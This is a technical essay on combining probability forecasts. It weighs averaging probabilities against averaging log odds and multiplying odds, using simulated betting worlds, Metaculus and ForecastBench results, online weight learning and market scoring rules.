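Neyman and Roughgarden see a similar result as an advantage of the log pool. In their example, one expert almost rules out the first of three outcomes, another almost rules out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two outcomes. The log pool gives the third outcome 94.6%, which is sensible if both experts are calibrated and have good evidence. In the election, Ann has nearly ruled out the second challenger and Ben has nearly ruled out the first, so only the governor is plausible to both. But if Ann or Ben is wrong, 58% is far too high for the governor.

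The essay argues for averaging probabilities when one forecaster has the right probability and we can't tell who. By the ordinary rules of probability, the event's chance is then the average of the forecasts, weighted by how likely each person is to be right. If one forecaster says 0.1%, another says 50%, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance is 25%, but the log pool gives 3%. Its expected log loss is 0.33 higher than the average's.

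Log odds also have no upper or lower limit, so one careless person can badly distort their average. If nine people say 50% and a tenth says one in a billion, the linear pool is 45% and the log pool is 11%. One of the replies gives an example in which the linear pool is distorted instead. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is then about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, and the log pool is about 1 in 20 million.

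Another reply points out that the same ten numbers could be forecasts for a different question, whether you will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people judge from the length of the sequence that this is very unlikely, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. We can't tell from the numbers alone which case we are in.

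### Matching the pool to the evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world*, the August 2026 study that also relates losses to decisions, works out which pooling rule is right in which situation. The researchers built ten artificial worlds, each a complete probability model that produces two reports and a yes-or-no outcome. They derived the correct combined probability for each world and checked it by simulating at least 100,000 rounds. They then had a bettor use various rules to bet at even odds for 100,000 rounds, and measured how much more slowly his capital grew than that of a bettor who knew the correct probability.

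Three of the worlds matter most for the choice between the pools:

- A question about "Cambridge" may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts, and each source answers for one of them. If the two readings are equally likely, the linear pool is correct.
- One model sees an image and another sees the accompanying text. Their evidence is independent, and both start from a probability of 50%. We should multiply their odds.
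- Two such models exaggerate, so that each reports log odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. The log pool is correct.

The next table gives the lost growth in bits per question, where one bit is a factor of two in capital.

| World | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, exaggerated | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

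After 100 questions, a loss of 0.089 bits per question leaves the bettor with about 1/478 of the ideal bettor's capital, and a loss of 0.002 bits leaves him with 87%. The bottom row is a counterexample to the essay's claim that averaging log odds is never correct, although an exaggeration of exactly two is a special case.

When forecasters have separate evidence, both pools are too cautious. Two independent reports of 80% should combine to 94% if both forecasters started from 50%, but either average leaves them at 80%. If they started from some other probability, we multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds, which would otherwise be counted twice. For Ann and Ben, the starting point matters more than the choice of pool. The right answer is Ben's 10% if they both started from 50%, because Ann has then learned nothing, Ann's 50% if they started from 10%, because Ben has then learned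 nothing, and 31% if they started from 20%.

Most real forecasters share some of their evidence. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it. One positive result raises the probability to about 1%. A second, independent positive would raise it to 9%, but it should count for less if the two tests tend to give the same false positives. The August 2026 study gave each source one shared observation and one of its own, then multiplied both sources' log odds by the same number and added the results. A multiplier of 0.5 gives the log pool, and a multiplier of 1 is the same as multiplying the two sources' odds together. The best multiplier, 0.6, still lost 0.044 bits per question because the right correction varied from one question to the next.

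The tests also covered decisions, such as whether to pay for a review that would catch a faulty answer. The linear pool, the log pool and the product of the odds all give a probability above 50% exactly when the two reports add up to more than 100%, so all three rules lead to the same decisions when a review costs half the loss it prevents. When the reports drew on separate evidence and a review cost a fifth of the loss, either average led to avoidable expenses of 0.182 per question, against a minimum of 0.165. For Ann and Ben's event, the choice between 25% and 30% matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between them.

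### Results from forecasting platforms

On the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging log odds has worked better than averaging probabilities. The table covers 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, which had a median of 78 forecasters. In the weighted columns, recent forecasts count for more.

| Method | Brier loss, weighted | Log loss, weighted | Brier loss, unweighted | Log loss, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
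| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Average log odds × 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The log pool's lead of 0.022 per question in weighted log loss adds up to about 19 over all the questions. If the questions had come one after another, someone who bet the log pool's probabilities at the linear pool's odds would have multiplied their money by about a hundred million. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved both pools by more than the difference between them.

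The bottom row shows the results of *extremizing*, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50% to correct for timid forecasters. In the weighted columns it slightly lowers the Brier loss but raises the log loss. Extremizing did better in a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which used forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized log pool had the lowest Brier loss, and the plain log pool beat the average probability.

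The evidence from AI forecasters is more mixed. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and datasets. They divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and compared 1,121 pairs of weaker models with the strongest single model in their group. They scored the forecasts with the Brier loss and tried both equal weights and weights fitted on half of the data.

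| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs within 5% of it or better | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Average log odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted weights on log odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, the two methods perform similarly. Fitted weights on probabilities did much better than fitted weights on log odds, but the weights on probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the rule is more general than a linear pool. For example, weights of 0.4 each turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. No weights on log odds can move two forecasts of 50%, because their log odds are zero. Some of the advantage may therefore come from correcting models that overrate the chance of Yes. Peng and colleagues also split the data at random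 by subquestion, so related parts of one question could fall into both halves, which may make both fitted rules look better than they are.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that forecasts each question five times and averages the results. On ForecastBench the system averages log odds, for reasons the paper calls "empirical, not formal", even though the guarantee under the Brier loss is for the average probability.

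### Learning the weights of a log pool

If we have a record, we can try to learn how much weight each forecaster deserves. Neyman and Roughgarden show that when a loss is bounded and we use the matching pool, the loss is a convex function of the weights. Adjusting the weights a little after each outcome then gives a regret of order √T against the best fixed weights, where T is the number of questions.

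Log loss has no upper limit, and Neyman and Roughgarden, in their later paper on no-regret learning, give an example in which every method of choosing weights fails. The method must choose the weights before it sees the forecasts for each question. Suppose it gives Ben at least half the weight on the first of 100 questions. Ben then gives the event a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, Ann gives it 50%, and it happens. The log pool is about e⁻⁵⁰ or lower, so its log loss is at least about 50. If Ann gives the right answer with certainty from then on, her total loss is 0.69, and the method can never catch up. If the method gives Ann more weight, the same example works with their forecasts swapped.

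They rule out such cases by assuming that every forecaster is calibrated, so an event to which Ben gives a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ almost never happens. Under this assumption, they construct a method whose expected regret grows as √T ln T. The result still holds if forecasters understate probabilities by at most a constant factor.

Linear pools don't require calibrated forecasters, because the universal fund learns their weights with a regret that grows only as ln T. We can do the same with log pools by giving each of 101 managers a different fixed weight on Ann, from 0% to 100%, and putting the managers in a fund. The fund's regret against the best of the 101 log pools is at most ln 101, or about 4.6, even if the forecasters are badly calibrated. This doesn't contradict the impossibility example, because the fund's forecast is an average of log pools and need not be a log pool with weights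 fixed in advance.

### Markets that act as pools

In Hanson's market, a risk-neutral trader moves the price all the way to his own probability, which erases the effect of earlier trades. Chakraborty and Das, in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, prove that a risk-averse trader moves the price only part of the way to his belief, and that the new price increases with both the old price and his belief. After several such traders each trade once, the price is a pool of the starting price and all their beliefs.

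In a market based on log loss, whether the price averages the traders' probabilities or their log odds depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose the price is 50% and Ben believes the probability is 10%. As before, the sponsor sets the size of the payoffs by choosing the constant b.

If Ben has *constant absolute risk aversion*, his willingness to take a given bet doesn't depend on how much money he has, and there is no limit on his debts. The new price is a log pool of the old price and his belief, with weight τ/(τ + b) on his belief, where τ measures his tolerance for risk. If τ equals b, he moves the price to 25%.

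If Ben has a limited budget B and values a gain of c at ln(e^((c + B)/b) − 1), the new price is a linear pool of the old price and his belief, with a weight of 1 − e^(−B/b) on his belief. With a budget of 0.693b, he can move the price as low as 25% or as high as 75%. Because his belief is 10%, he stops 10% of the way up that range, at 30%.

Chakraborty and Das prove that only these two ways of valuing money produce exactly these pools. The one that produces the linear pool looks contrived, since it makes Ben's attitude to risk depend on the sponsor's b. But when his money is small compared with b, its formula is close to the logarithm that a Kelly bettor uses. This fits the earlier result for a market of Kelly bettors, where the price is also a linear pool.

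In Hanson's market, however, the order of the traders matters. If three traders in turn each put half the weight on their own belief, their final weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the starting price has weight 1/8. Giving later traders more weight is reasonable if they know more.

### Choosing by situation

- For one question and forecasters with no record, the choice depends on what they know. If they share most of their evidence, average the log odds when the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters, and the probabilities when it doesn't. If both forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the two pools differ by at most about six percentage points.
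- If the forecasters have separate evidence, estimate the probability they started from, multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds. If you can't tell how much evidence they share, the log pool is a cautious compromise.
- If one forecaster is probably right but you don't know which, average the probabilities. Do the same if the answers have to stay consistent when you divide a question into several outcomes.
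- For many questions whose outcomes arrive one at a time, run a fund, and enter the linear pool and the log pool as members.
- If you already have a long record, fit the weights on the earlier questions and test them on the later ones. Before fitting a log pool, check whether events that a forecaster called nearly impossible have happened, because a single such forecast can ruin it.
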